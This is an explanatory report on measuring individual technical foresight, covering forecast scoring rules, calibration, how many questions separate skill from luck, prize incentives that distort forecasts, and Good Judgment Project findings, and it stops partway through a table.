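# Can Technical Foresight Be Measured in Individuals and Selected For?

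## What technical foresight is and how a forecast is scored

Technical foresight is the ability to predict how technology and research will turn out more accurately than other people with the same information. Research funders, companies and laboratories rely on it when they choose what to build or whom to hire, but they usually judge it by a person's reputation or a story about one correct prediction. Psychologists and statisticians have developed more exact ways to measure foresight in general, mostly with questions about politics, economics and the weather. In their basic method, a forecaster states the probability of an outcome that anyone can check later.

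The phrase "from the same information" distinguishes foresight from access to information. An engineer who has already tested next year's chip will predict its speed better than an outsider because of that access. Similarly, a person who waits until the last week to forecast has more evidence than a person who forecast in the first. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) defines foresight as a personal ability, distinct from any method of forecasting, and includes time in the definition, so that late errors count for more than early ones.

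### Three skills under one name

Technical foresight covers at least three skills. One is predicting dated events and measurements, such as the price of a battery pack in two years or the best score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) by December. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the actual best score was 40.7%. For the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasters learn within a year or so how accurate they were.

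Predicting the long-run course of a technology is harder to check. Someone who foresees which energy source will dominate in 2060 gets almost no feedback along the way. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, list slow feedback and the lack of good short-term stand-ins for the distant outcome among the obstacles to forecasting tournaments on such subjects. *Futurist predictions* points out that very few people who now make predictions 10 to 50 years out have any track record.

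The remaining skill is predicting which research will succeed. In its narrowest form, this means guessing the result of one experiment. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) asked 208 academic experts how 15 treatments, some offering money and some not, would affect people's effort at a task. The broadest form is what scientists call research taste, which *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Research taste is much harder to score. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) showed people summaries of recent machine-learning papers and asked them to choose between two next steps, one of which the paper's authors had recommended. Ten participants chose the authors' direction in 58 of 95 cases. This score measures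 agreement with the authors, and nobody knows whether the authors were right. Citation counts are a poor alternative because, as Trehan and Chopra note, they depend more on visibility and prestige than on quality, and take years to accumulate.

A person might have one of these skills without the others. For example, someone can extrapolate a benchmark score without knowing which research project will produce the gain.

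### Why vague claims, hindsight and reputation fail

In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, dismissed the iPhone's chances of winning any "significant market share". The remark often tops lists of the worst technology predictions, but it is hard to mark wrong because Ballmer didn't specify which market he meant or what share would be significant. According to Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, the iPhone held 42% of the American smartphone market and 6% of the world market for all mobile phones.

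Words for probability have the same defect. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, asked colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to a book excerpt published by the Wharton Leadership Center. Forecasters can also excuse a miss by saying that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments*. The second excuse is especially convenient in technology, where most predictions could still come true. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reviewed old forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and imprecise wording was the first obstacle it listed to learning from them.

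Identifying foresight by looking for people who predicted a big surprise selects on the outcome. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a person who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts them, while a person who overreacts to every hint predicts them often and is sometimes right. In their field data, three years of quarterly interest rate and inflation forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*, the forecasters who had big successes by going against the consensus were the worst over the long run, according to Warwick Business School's summary, *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang extends the warning to people who once predicted a disruptive technology, though the field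 data cover only economic forecasts.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the mechanism with a simulation of two forecasters. One makes the best possible prediction of a random quantity, and the other, the "extremist", always adds 2.5 to that prediction. Over 10,000 cases the extremist's average error is about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64). But if an observer checks only the highest 5% or so of outcomes, the extremist has the smaller average error (1.16 against 1.35). An employer who interviews only people who foresaw the last great breakthrough is making the second kind of comparison.

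Memory may distort the record further through hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been more likely once one knows that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied this bias in a famous 1975 experiment. Replications have been mixed, with FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* listing one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures. But judging by hindsight would be flawed even if observers had perfect memories, because the extremist would still win that comparison.

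Reputation is no better a guide to foresight. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent two decades collecting some 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on political and economic affairs. In *The problem with punditry*, in The Jerusalem Post, he sided with sceptics who suspect that more famous experts are less accurate. One plausible reason is that broadcasters want confident guests. Among DellaVigna and Pope's experts, full professors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than assistant professors, and *Predicting Experimental Results* found no measure of expertise that improved accuracy. Both findings show that standing is an unreliable proxy for foresight, but they come from outside technology, so they don't establish how unreliable it is among engineers.

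### From a probability to a score

A precisely worded question removes most of these escapes. "Will the average price of an electric-car battery pack fall below $80 per kilowatt-hour by 31 December, according to a named industry survey?" has a date, a threshold and a source, so it will resolve, meaning that everyone can eventually agree on yes or no. The forecaster then answers with a probability instead of a vague adverb.

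A single probability is still neither right nor wrong. A prediction market put a 75% chance on the US Supreme Court striking down President Obama's health law. When the court upheld it, a *New York Times* journalist called the forecast wrong, though the market had given that result a 25% chance. To score forecasts, one can assign each a penalty and average the penalties over many questions.

The most common penalty is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is (q − X)², where q is the stated probability of "yes" and X is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is better for both. Suppose three people answer the battery question and the price does fall below $80:

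| Forecaster | Stated probability of "yes" | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | −ln 0.9 = 0.11 |
| Ben | 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | −ln 0.6 = 0.51 |
| Cleo | 20% | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | −ln 0.2 = 1.61 |

If the price had stayed above $80, Ana would have come last, with a Brier score of 0.81. A person who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

The two scores differ mainly at the extremes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite log score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, thinks this infinite penalty can be appropriate, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong result has no money left to bet. Both scores are widely used. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment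 Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score.

Published scores are directly comparable only when they use the same scale. Some studies add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles the result. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the example of a forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time. That forecaster scores 0.32 on the project's scale and 0.16 on the scale in the table above.

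### Why honesty is the best policy

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. The Brier score is strictly proper. Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes and q the one they report. Their expected score is:

E[(q − X)²] = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

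The forecaster has no control over p(1 − p). The other term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than p worsens the expected score. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.30 if they report 100% to look decisive. But an error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 on average, far less than the swing that luck produces on a single question, which is why short track records are so noisy.

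The linear score gives forecasters the probability they assigned to the actual outcome, so someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects the highest score by claiming 100%. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes this score as common but not proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that counting forecasts as right or wrong, according to which side of 50% they fell on, is proper but not strictly proper, so it cannot distinguish a forecast of 51% from one of 99%.

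Prizes can also remove the incentive for honest forecasts that a proper score creates. MacKay's mathematics department at the University of York runs tournaments on football championships. MacKay warns that if the winner takes the whole prize, players who are a little behind near the end will gamble on extreme probabilities instead of reporting their real ones. An employer who promised the job to the top scorer would create the same incentive. MacKay recommends making rewards proportional to the score and collecting every forecast in advance.

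### Calibration and discrimination

An average Brier score mixes two abilities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that things a person calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Imagine 200 questions, of which 60 resolve "yes", and three forecasters:

- Dora says 30% every time. Her calibration is perfect and her discrimination is nil, and she scores 0.21.
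- Emil says 90% on 50 questions, of which 45 come true, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 come true. He is just as well calibrated as Dora, but he has sorted the questions, and he scores 0.09.
- Finn sorts them exactly as Emil does but says 100% and 0%. His overconfidence raises his score to 0.10.

MacKay derives the general formula: Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + f(1 − f), where f is the share of questions that resolved "yes". For Finn that is 0.01 − 0.12 + 0.21. (Statisticians usually call the first two terms "reliability" and "resolution", words that have other meanings in psychological testing and in forecasting tournaments.) The distinction matters in practice because an employer can correct for Finn's overconfidence by moving his probabilities toward the middle, but no such adjustment can make Dora's forecasts informative.

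### Better than what?

A forecaster's score depends on the questions as well as on skill. Where it rains one day in ten, anyone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every morning will score 0.09. Where it rains on half of all days, forecasting 50% every morning will score 0.25. MacKay concludes that scores from tournaments with different questions cannot be compared fairly. People have to answer the same questions, and their scores need to be shown beside a baseline.

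The simplest baseline is to forecast no change. In the 2025 AI survey, it would have done badly on the benchmarks, all of which rose steeply. But it beat the crowd on the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. That share started at about 0.4% and ended at about 0.6%, while the median forecast was 2%. No-change forecasts can also score well by ignoring rare events. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of occurring each year. It happens once in 50 years on average, and until it does, someone who forecasts 0% has a better record than someone who correctly forecasts 2%. Even over 50 years with one catastrophe, their average Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.0200 and 0.0196. But the log score separates them sharply, because it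 gives the 0% forecaster an infinite penalty when the catastrophe occurs.

Trend extrapolation, which continues the recent rate of change, is usually a harder baseline to beat. Epoch AI estimates that tripling the AI companies' true end-of-2024 revenue would have given about $19 billion, closer to the final $30.4 billion than the median forecast was. The crowd's average forecast is harder still to beat. In DellaVigna and Pope's data, the average of all the experts' forecasts was more accurate than nearly every individual expert, so even matching the crowd is unusual.

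Jaffe and Sherburn show how to set a baseline and a lower limit for the error in forecasts of research results. They asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, given the earlier results from the same project. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.608, in units of the typical change between experiments, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.561. They re-ran some of the experiments to see how much results vary by chance, and estimated that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211. Skill can therefore be measured only between the baselines and this minimum, and the best models' errors were about halfway between them.

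### Three tests for a measure that could select people

Even when the questions are well made, a measure of foresight has to pass three tests before a good score is a reason to hire someone.

To show skill, people must keep their ranking on new questions, because someone would win a tournament even if every entrant guessed at random. MacKay won the department's 2010 World Cup contest by 0.002 over 64 matches and concluded that the win was probably luck. The evidence that rankings can last comes mostly from geopolitics, where Tetlock and colleagues found that the top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", did not fall back toward the average the following year.

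The ranking must also hold in the domain and over the time range that matter to the organization. The questions in that tournament covered topics such as oil prices, naval clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. A laboratory wants to know who can foresee how a new material will behave, perhaps ten years out, and a person's rank on the tournament's questions may not match their rank on questions like that.

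Finally, the measure must predict performance at work. Psychologists who study hiring call the correlation between a selection measure and later performance its predictive validity. A forecasting score could be stable and specific to technology but still have very low predictive validity. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock observed that political experts are very good at posing questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options, but not very good at forecasting. Much of a researcher's job may consist of the first three activities. Testing whether a forecasting score predicts performance requires scoring people before they are hired and comparing the scores with their later work.

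## How many forecasts it takes to tell skill from luck

A forecaster's ranking can carry over to new questions only if it came from skill. Luck can easily hide skill in a short record, and MacKay calculates how many questions it takes for skill to outweigh luck.

### The error in a score difference

Suppose two people answer the same question, one stating the probability q and the other q′. The gap between their Brier scores is:

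D = (q′ − X)² − (q − X)² = (q′ − q)(q′ + q − 2X)

Only the outcome X is uncertain. If the true probability of "yes" is p, the variance of D is 4p(1 − p)(q′ − q)². The factor 4p(1 − p) equals 1 when p is 50% and is smaller otherwise.

Let δ be the root-mean-square difference between the two people's forecasts (the square root of their average squared difference). Over N independent questions, the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores is at most δ/√N, because averaging divides the variance by N.

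If one person always reports the true probability and another is always ten percentage points off, sometimes above and sometimes below, the expected gap between their Brier scores is 0.01. On a single question with a true probability near 50%, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.1, ten times as large. Over 100 questions, the standard deviation of the average gap falls to 0.01, and the worse forecaster still has about a 16% chance of finishing ahead. After 400 questions, the expected gap is two standard deviations and that chance is about 2%. When the true probabilities are near 10%, the variance is multiplied by 4p(1 − p) = 0.36, so 144 questions are enough to reduce the chance to about 2%.

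The general formula for a gap of two standard deviations is N = 16p(1 − p)/δ², which gives these numbers of questions:

| Error of the worse forecaster | True probabilities near 50% | True probabilities near 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 576 |
| 10 points | 400 | 144 |
| 20 points | 100 | 36 |

These numbers are optimistic, because when the expected gap is two standard deviations, the observed gap will be smaller than that about half the time. Raising the chance of observing a gap of at least two standard deviations to 80% in the 400-question example takes about 800 questions. Real comparisons are also between two imperfect forecasters. If one is typically off by 10 points and the other by 15, and their errors are unrelated, the expected gap is 0.0125 but δ is 0.18. On questions with probabilities near 50%, it then takes about 830 questions for the expected gap to reach two standard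 deviations.

Nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, but an organizer can calculate δ from the forecasts alone. MacKay's rule of thumb is that when two people's forecasts typically differ by 0.1, a score gap of more than 0.02 over 100 questions is good evidence that one is better. In the department's World Cup contest, MacKay could rank the leading players confidently only to within three to five places.

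All of this assumes that both people answered the same questions, which cancels much of the luck. On questions with a true probability of 90%, the perfect forecaster and one who always says 80% need to answer 144 shared questions before the expected gap between their scores reaches two standard deviations. If they answer different questions, they need 3,600 each.

Practitioners often recommend about 100 questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project (the geopolitical tournament that produced the superforecasters), gives that figure for separating consistently accurate people from lucky guessers. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organizers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. As the table shows, 100 questions are enough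 to separate a very good forecaster from one who is typically 20 points off, but not to rank good forecasters against each other.

### Surprises that settle many questions at once

The δ/√N formula assumes that the questions are independent, which technology questions often aren't. A single unexpected advance could push the answers to most of forty questions about AI benchmarks, chip sales and company revenue in the same direction, so they may provide less evidence than forty independent questions would. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) consider the extreme case in which every question is a copy of the first. The copies add no information, so asking more of them can't make any method of picking a winner more reliable.

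In most real sets of questions, the score gaps are partly correlated. If the gaps on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then N questions are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 400 questions are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help much, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 in this case.

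The correlation between score gaps depends on the forecasters as well as on the world. On two questions i and j, the covariance of the score gaps is 4dᵢdⱼ times the covariance of the outcomes, where dᵢ is the difference between the two people's forecasts on question i. If one person is more optimistic on every question, the shared luck accumulates, but if that person is higher on half the questions and lower on the rest, most of it cancels. Someone who expects faster progress than everyone else is therefore making one large bet, however many questions they answer. The same questions are a much fairer test of someone who disagrees with the field about particular technologies.

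Organizers can reduce the problem by spreading questions over unrelated fields and several years. They can also ask which of two technologies will be ahead on a given date, since a general speed-up affects both. Small sets of questions are especially vulnerable. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* points out that one question can account for most of the variation in scores.

### Why the winner is seldom the best forecaster

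Top scorers tend to do worse the next time, even if their ability hasn't changed, because a high score usually reflects both skill and good luck, and only the skill carries over. This is called regression to the mean. For example, if skill varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.02 in Brier score, and luck over 100 questions has the same standard deviation, skill accounts for half of the variance. A person who finishes 0.06 ahead of the average should then expect to be only about 0.03 ahead on the next 100 questions. Over 400 questions, the standard deviation of luck would fall to 0.01 and skill would account for 80% of the variance, so a person with the same lead should expect to be about 0.048 ahead the next time.

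The superforecasters largely escaped this effect, but the Good Judgment Project also put them together in elite teams, so their later scores reflect both the benefit of good teammates and the project's success in selecting them.

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) shows that skill is even harder to tell from luck when judging a tournament's outright winner. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%. Each contestant had a fixed typical error and forecast that far above or below the true probability at random. In contests between two people, as expected, someone with a 10-point error usually beat someone with a 15-point error, winning 78% of the time.

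Aldous then simulated a tournament with 300 contestants, whose errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

The winner of a large forecasting tournament may not be one of the best forecasters. The best forecasters give nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score. Less accurate people's forecasts scatter around the truth, and with enough of them, a few will happen to err in the direction that events take. Aldous illustrates this with 100 questions whose true probabilities are all 50%, scored so that lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so has around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. In a field of 300 with errors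 of up to 30 percentage points, the winning score should be about 23, and it could easily come from the 100th or 200th best person.

This extreme result requires some contestants to be almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 15 points, to a range of 15 to 45, better forecasters became more likely to win than worse ones. But the winners and the top ten finishers were still less concentrated among the very best forecasters than one might guess. Technology questions probably resemble this version more closely, since few people's probabilities are likely to be close to the truth.

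The simulations also treat forecasters' errors as independent. Aldous notes that real forecasters work from the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction, so their forecasts would be spread less evenly across the possible range. The simulations are good evidence that winning a tournament is weak proof of being the best forecaster, but they can't show how often a less skilled forecaster wins a real one.

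The number of entrants matters for the same reason. If 527 people had no skill advantage over a baseline, about 12 of them would still beat it by two standard deviations. Correcting for this raises the threshold to about 3.7 standard deviations, which raises the number of questions needed in the earlier example from 400 to about 1,400. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, applied a correction of this kind to ForecastBench, a public leaderboard for human and AI forecasters that had tested 527 entrants by August 2026. Many of its questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the market price before they forecast. After the correction, no entrant had beaten that price. Two came close, one of which was the median forecast of a group of superforecasters.

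### Prizes that reward exaggeration

Contestants can also make the results less informative on purpose, because a prize for the winner rewards exaggerated forecasts.

Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters competing for a prize on one event. One believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other says 90%. If the first forecaster is honest, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they say 95% instead, they win if it happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

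Some contestants adjust their forecasts to improve their chance of winning. Kaggle runs machine-learning competitions that recruiters use to find people to hire, including an annual contest to predict American college basketball games. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that they had modelled both the games and what competitors would submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five place. A leader may instead have an incentive to be cautious. While ahead in the last few games of the 2010 World Cup contest, MacKay submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones they had calculated, to protect the lead.

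Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found similar incentives on public forecasting sites. They argue that Metaculus tournaments encouraged people to distort their probabilities for a chance at a prize and discouraged them from sharing information. According to *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, the distortion is greater when there are fewer questions, as in an employer's short test.

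Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule can make honesty strictly the best policy if it picks the winner without any element of chance. There are only finitely many ways for such a rule to award the prize, but infinitely many probabilities that a person could report, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as honest ones. Their solution is a lottery. Let Sᵢ be 1 minus forecaster i's Brier score on a question. With n forecasters, the chance that forecaster i wins is:

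(1/n) × (1 + Sᵢ − the average S of the others)

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls according to how their score compares with the others'. Forecasters can't control each other's scores, so they can improve their chances only by raising their own expected score, and under a proper scoring rule they do that by reporting what they actually believe. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%.

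Skill barely affects who wins this lottery. With n forecasters, nobody can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the chance that the most accurate person wins approaches 100%. The same method can rank people by the number of lotteries they won, or choose someone to hire for their accuracy on future questions.

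But this method needs a very large number of questions to identify the better forecaster reliably. On questions near 50%, the perfect forecaster beats the one who is ten points off in only 50.5% of lotteries, so a lead of two standard deviations takes about 40,000 questions instead of 400. The method also assumes that the questions are independent and that forecasters see them that way, and a list of related technology questions would violate this assumption. The single lottery still rewards honesty in that case, but it is too random to be a sensible way to fill a job.

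For an organization with a few hundred questions at most, the extra noise would probably do more harm than the exaggeration it prevents. It is more practical to use forecasts that people made before they knew a job depended on them. Choosing the highest scorer is then reasonable, because Witkowski and colleagues show that the top scorer is close to the best forecaster when reports are honest and there are enough questions.

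### How the choice of score changes who looks skilled

Different proper scoring rules can rank the same two forecasters differently. Witkowski and colleagues consider an event with a true probability of 70%, which one person forecasts at 90% and another at 51%. The person who said 51% has the better expected Brier score, because their forecast is 19 points off instead of 20. The spherical score, another strictly proper rule, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the forecast probability of the event. Higher spherical scores are better, and the person who said 90% has an expected score of 0.73 against 0.71.

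How the scoring handles time has a larger effect. Questions in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 112 days on average, and forecasters could join late and revise their forecasts at any point. The project usually averaged a person's daily Brier scores from their first forecast onward, so people could improve their scores by waiting until the answer was nearly obvious.

Schuler and colleagues compare this with several alternatives. One fills in the missing days with the average score of the people who had already forecast, but latecomers still benefit from the crowd's improvement over time. Another uses the score for an uninformed guess, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question. Their own time-weighted Brier score does the same, but also weights each day's error more heavily as the end approaches. In the linear version, day 100 counts 100 times as much as day 1.

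Suppose three people are scored on a question that stays open for 100 days and resolves "yes". Gita says 40% for the first 50 days and 90% for the rest. Hugo says 90% for the first 50 days and 40% for the rest. Ines makes no forecast until day 91, when she says 90%.

| Forecaster | Brier score over days with a forecast | Missing days counted as 50% | Linear time-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.098 |
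| Hugo | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.272 |
| Ines | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.205 |

Ines comes first, last or second, depending on the score.

Schuler and colleagues tested the scores on simulated forecasters whose true skill they knew, and on real data from 9,694 people and 498 questions in the Good Judgment Project. In the main simulations, the time-weighted scores tracked true skill better than the ordinary Brier score did, but skilled people also tended to start forecasting earlier. When the researchers removed the links between skill and behaviour such as starting late, the time-weighted scores lost their advantage.

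In the real data, the ordinary Brier score agreed only moderately with the other scores, with regression coefficients between 0.63 and 0.69. The linear time-weighted score and the score that counted missing days as 50% were almost interchangeable, with a coefficient of 0.99. Most of the practical difference therefore came from penalizing people for not forecasting, and weighting late errors more heavily added little.

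Schuler and colleagues recommend the linear time-weighted score as the default, partly because it gave the largest advantage to superforecasters. That advantage is limited support for the score, because superforecasters may also have been unusually active, and a score that penalizes missing days would favour them for that reason alone.

The study's most surprising claim is that training and teamwork may not improve foresight. The project randomly assigned some people to a short course in probability and others to teams, and both groups had slightly better ordinary Brier scores. The benefit disappeared on the scores that account for timing. Schuler and colleagues suggest that courses and team meetings take time and so delay people's forecasts. If so, trained people may still have been more accurate when they did forecast, which is what many employers would care about. The original effects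 were also small, and the study used very strict confidence intervals (99.92%) because it made many comparisons, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Weighting late errors more heavily also seems to conflict with the reason for wanting foresight. In an earlier paper, *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) argue that predicting next year's sales to within 1% is more impressive a year ahead than five days ahead. Yet the time-weighted score ranks Gita, who was wrong early and right late, far above Hugo, who was right early. Schuler and colleagues argue that questions get easier over time, so someone who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky at the start. They recognize that managers often have to act on early forecasts, but reply that only people with real foresight will be right early repeatedly.

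That reply is reasonable, but a large enough sample of early forecasts would identify those people without giving extra weight to late ones. A laboratory that must commit to a battery design in March gains nothing from a forecaster who reaches the right answer in November. It could score everyone's forecasts as they stood on the day of the decision, and the score would still be proper.

Forecasters are harder to compare when they answer different questions at different times. One solution is to use item response models from educational testing, which estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann recommend these models for measuring forecasting skill. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that models that account for when forecasts were made assess skill better than simpler scores.

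### Getting more information from each question

The usual way of identifying elite forecasters is slow and expensive. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), it takes thousands of people and hundreds of questions over several years. In *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) propose a scoring method to find skilled people sooner. Any such method has to get more evidence about skill from each question.

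Scoring the same forecast every day isn't enough, because an unlucky outcome affects every score on its question. Schuler and colleagues' data contain 414,168 scores but only 498 outcomes. Asking people to forecast a number is more useful, because it shows how far off each person was. The answer to "Will the price be above $80?" shows only which side of $80 the price fell on. If prices vary around their expected value in a bell curve and the threshold is in the middle, the 400-question comparison needs only about 250 questions when people forecast the price.

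Scoring people against the crowd's forecast instead of the outcome reduces the number of questions needed even further. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) presents this as a way to evaluate people before any question resolves. It also removes the randomness of the outcome, which *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* identifies as a source of error in measuring skill. If the crowd's probability were exactly right, a single question would separate the perfect forecaster from the one who is ten points off. But when the crowd is wrong, this method gives bad scores to the people who are right, and they are the ones an organization looking for technical foresight most wants to find.

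## What forecasting tournaments show about lasting individual skill

The largest test of whether forecasters keep their ranking on new questions was a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, organized it under a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five university-based groups recruited forecasters, asked them the same questions and competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers launched one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project, in 2011. After the second year IARPA funded only that group, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions over the tournament's four years.

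### How the project recruited and sorted people

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of those who qualified, 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions in a year received a flat payment ($150 in the first year, $250 in the second), so the main reward for accuracy was a place on the leaderboard.

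In those two years 199 questions resolved, after being open for anywhere from two days to more than a year. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, and some might have picked easier ones, so the researchers standardized the scores by comparing each person with everyone else who had answered the same question.

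In the first year, the project randomly gave some volunteers a 45-minute course in probability and others a course in imagining scenarios, and left the rest untrained. The probability course taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. The project also randomly assigned people to work alone, work alone while seeing the crowd's forecasts, join an online team, or trade in a prediction market. At the end of the year it took the five best people from each of the 12 combinations of training and working condition, about the top 2%, and put these 60 superforecasters into five elite teams of 12. It promoted a new group of top performers each year.

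The table shows average second-year Brier scores for forecasts made at different times while a question was open. The published scores use the doubled scale, so they are halved here.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained in probability | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Ordinary team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
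| Ordinary team, trained in probability | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters in elite teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last.

Training made much less difference than that. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a later version of the course over all four years, and it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%, according to a passage quoted by AI Impacts. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that working in teams or prediction markets added a further gain of roughly 10%. The time-weighted reanalysis found that these benefits disappeared on scores that penalize late starters. But the 2014 regressions had already controlled for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of revisions, and both benefits remained. This suggests that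 trained people and team members did make better forecasts once they started forecasting.

### How much of a ranking survives a year

The two most quoted figures in the field come from this project. Accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. AI Impacts cites the same page of *Superforecasting*, a popular book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, for both. That is a thin basis for such widely quoted figures, and other analyses of the project's data give correlations from about 0.4 to above 0.7.

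The high estimates come from Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), who used the same data to study forecasters' written reasoning in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. As a benchmark, they correlated forecasters' accuracy in one season with their accuracy in the next. The correlations were 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71 for the three pairs of seasons, with 209 to 511 people in each.

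These figures partly measure how active people were, because Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's average standardized score by the share of questions they had answered. If two people both beat the average by half a standard deviation on every question they try, but one answers 80% of the questions and the other 20%, their scores are 0.40 and 0.10. If both do the same the following year, the gap will reappear, though neither is the better forecaster. The analysis also covers only people who answered at least five questions in the first season and wrote explanations for at least five in the second, which leaves out anyone who lost interest.

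*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports much lower figures for leaderboard ranks, where people who skipped a question received the median score for it. It also reports a higher figure for 515 people who worked alone, based on comparing each person's scores on two random halves of their questions.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
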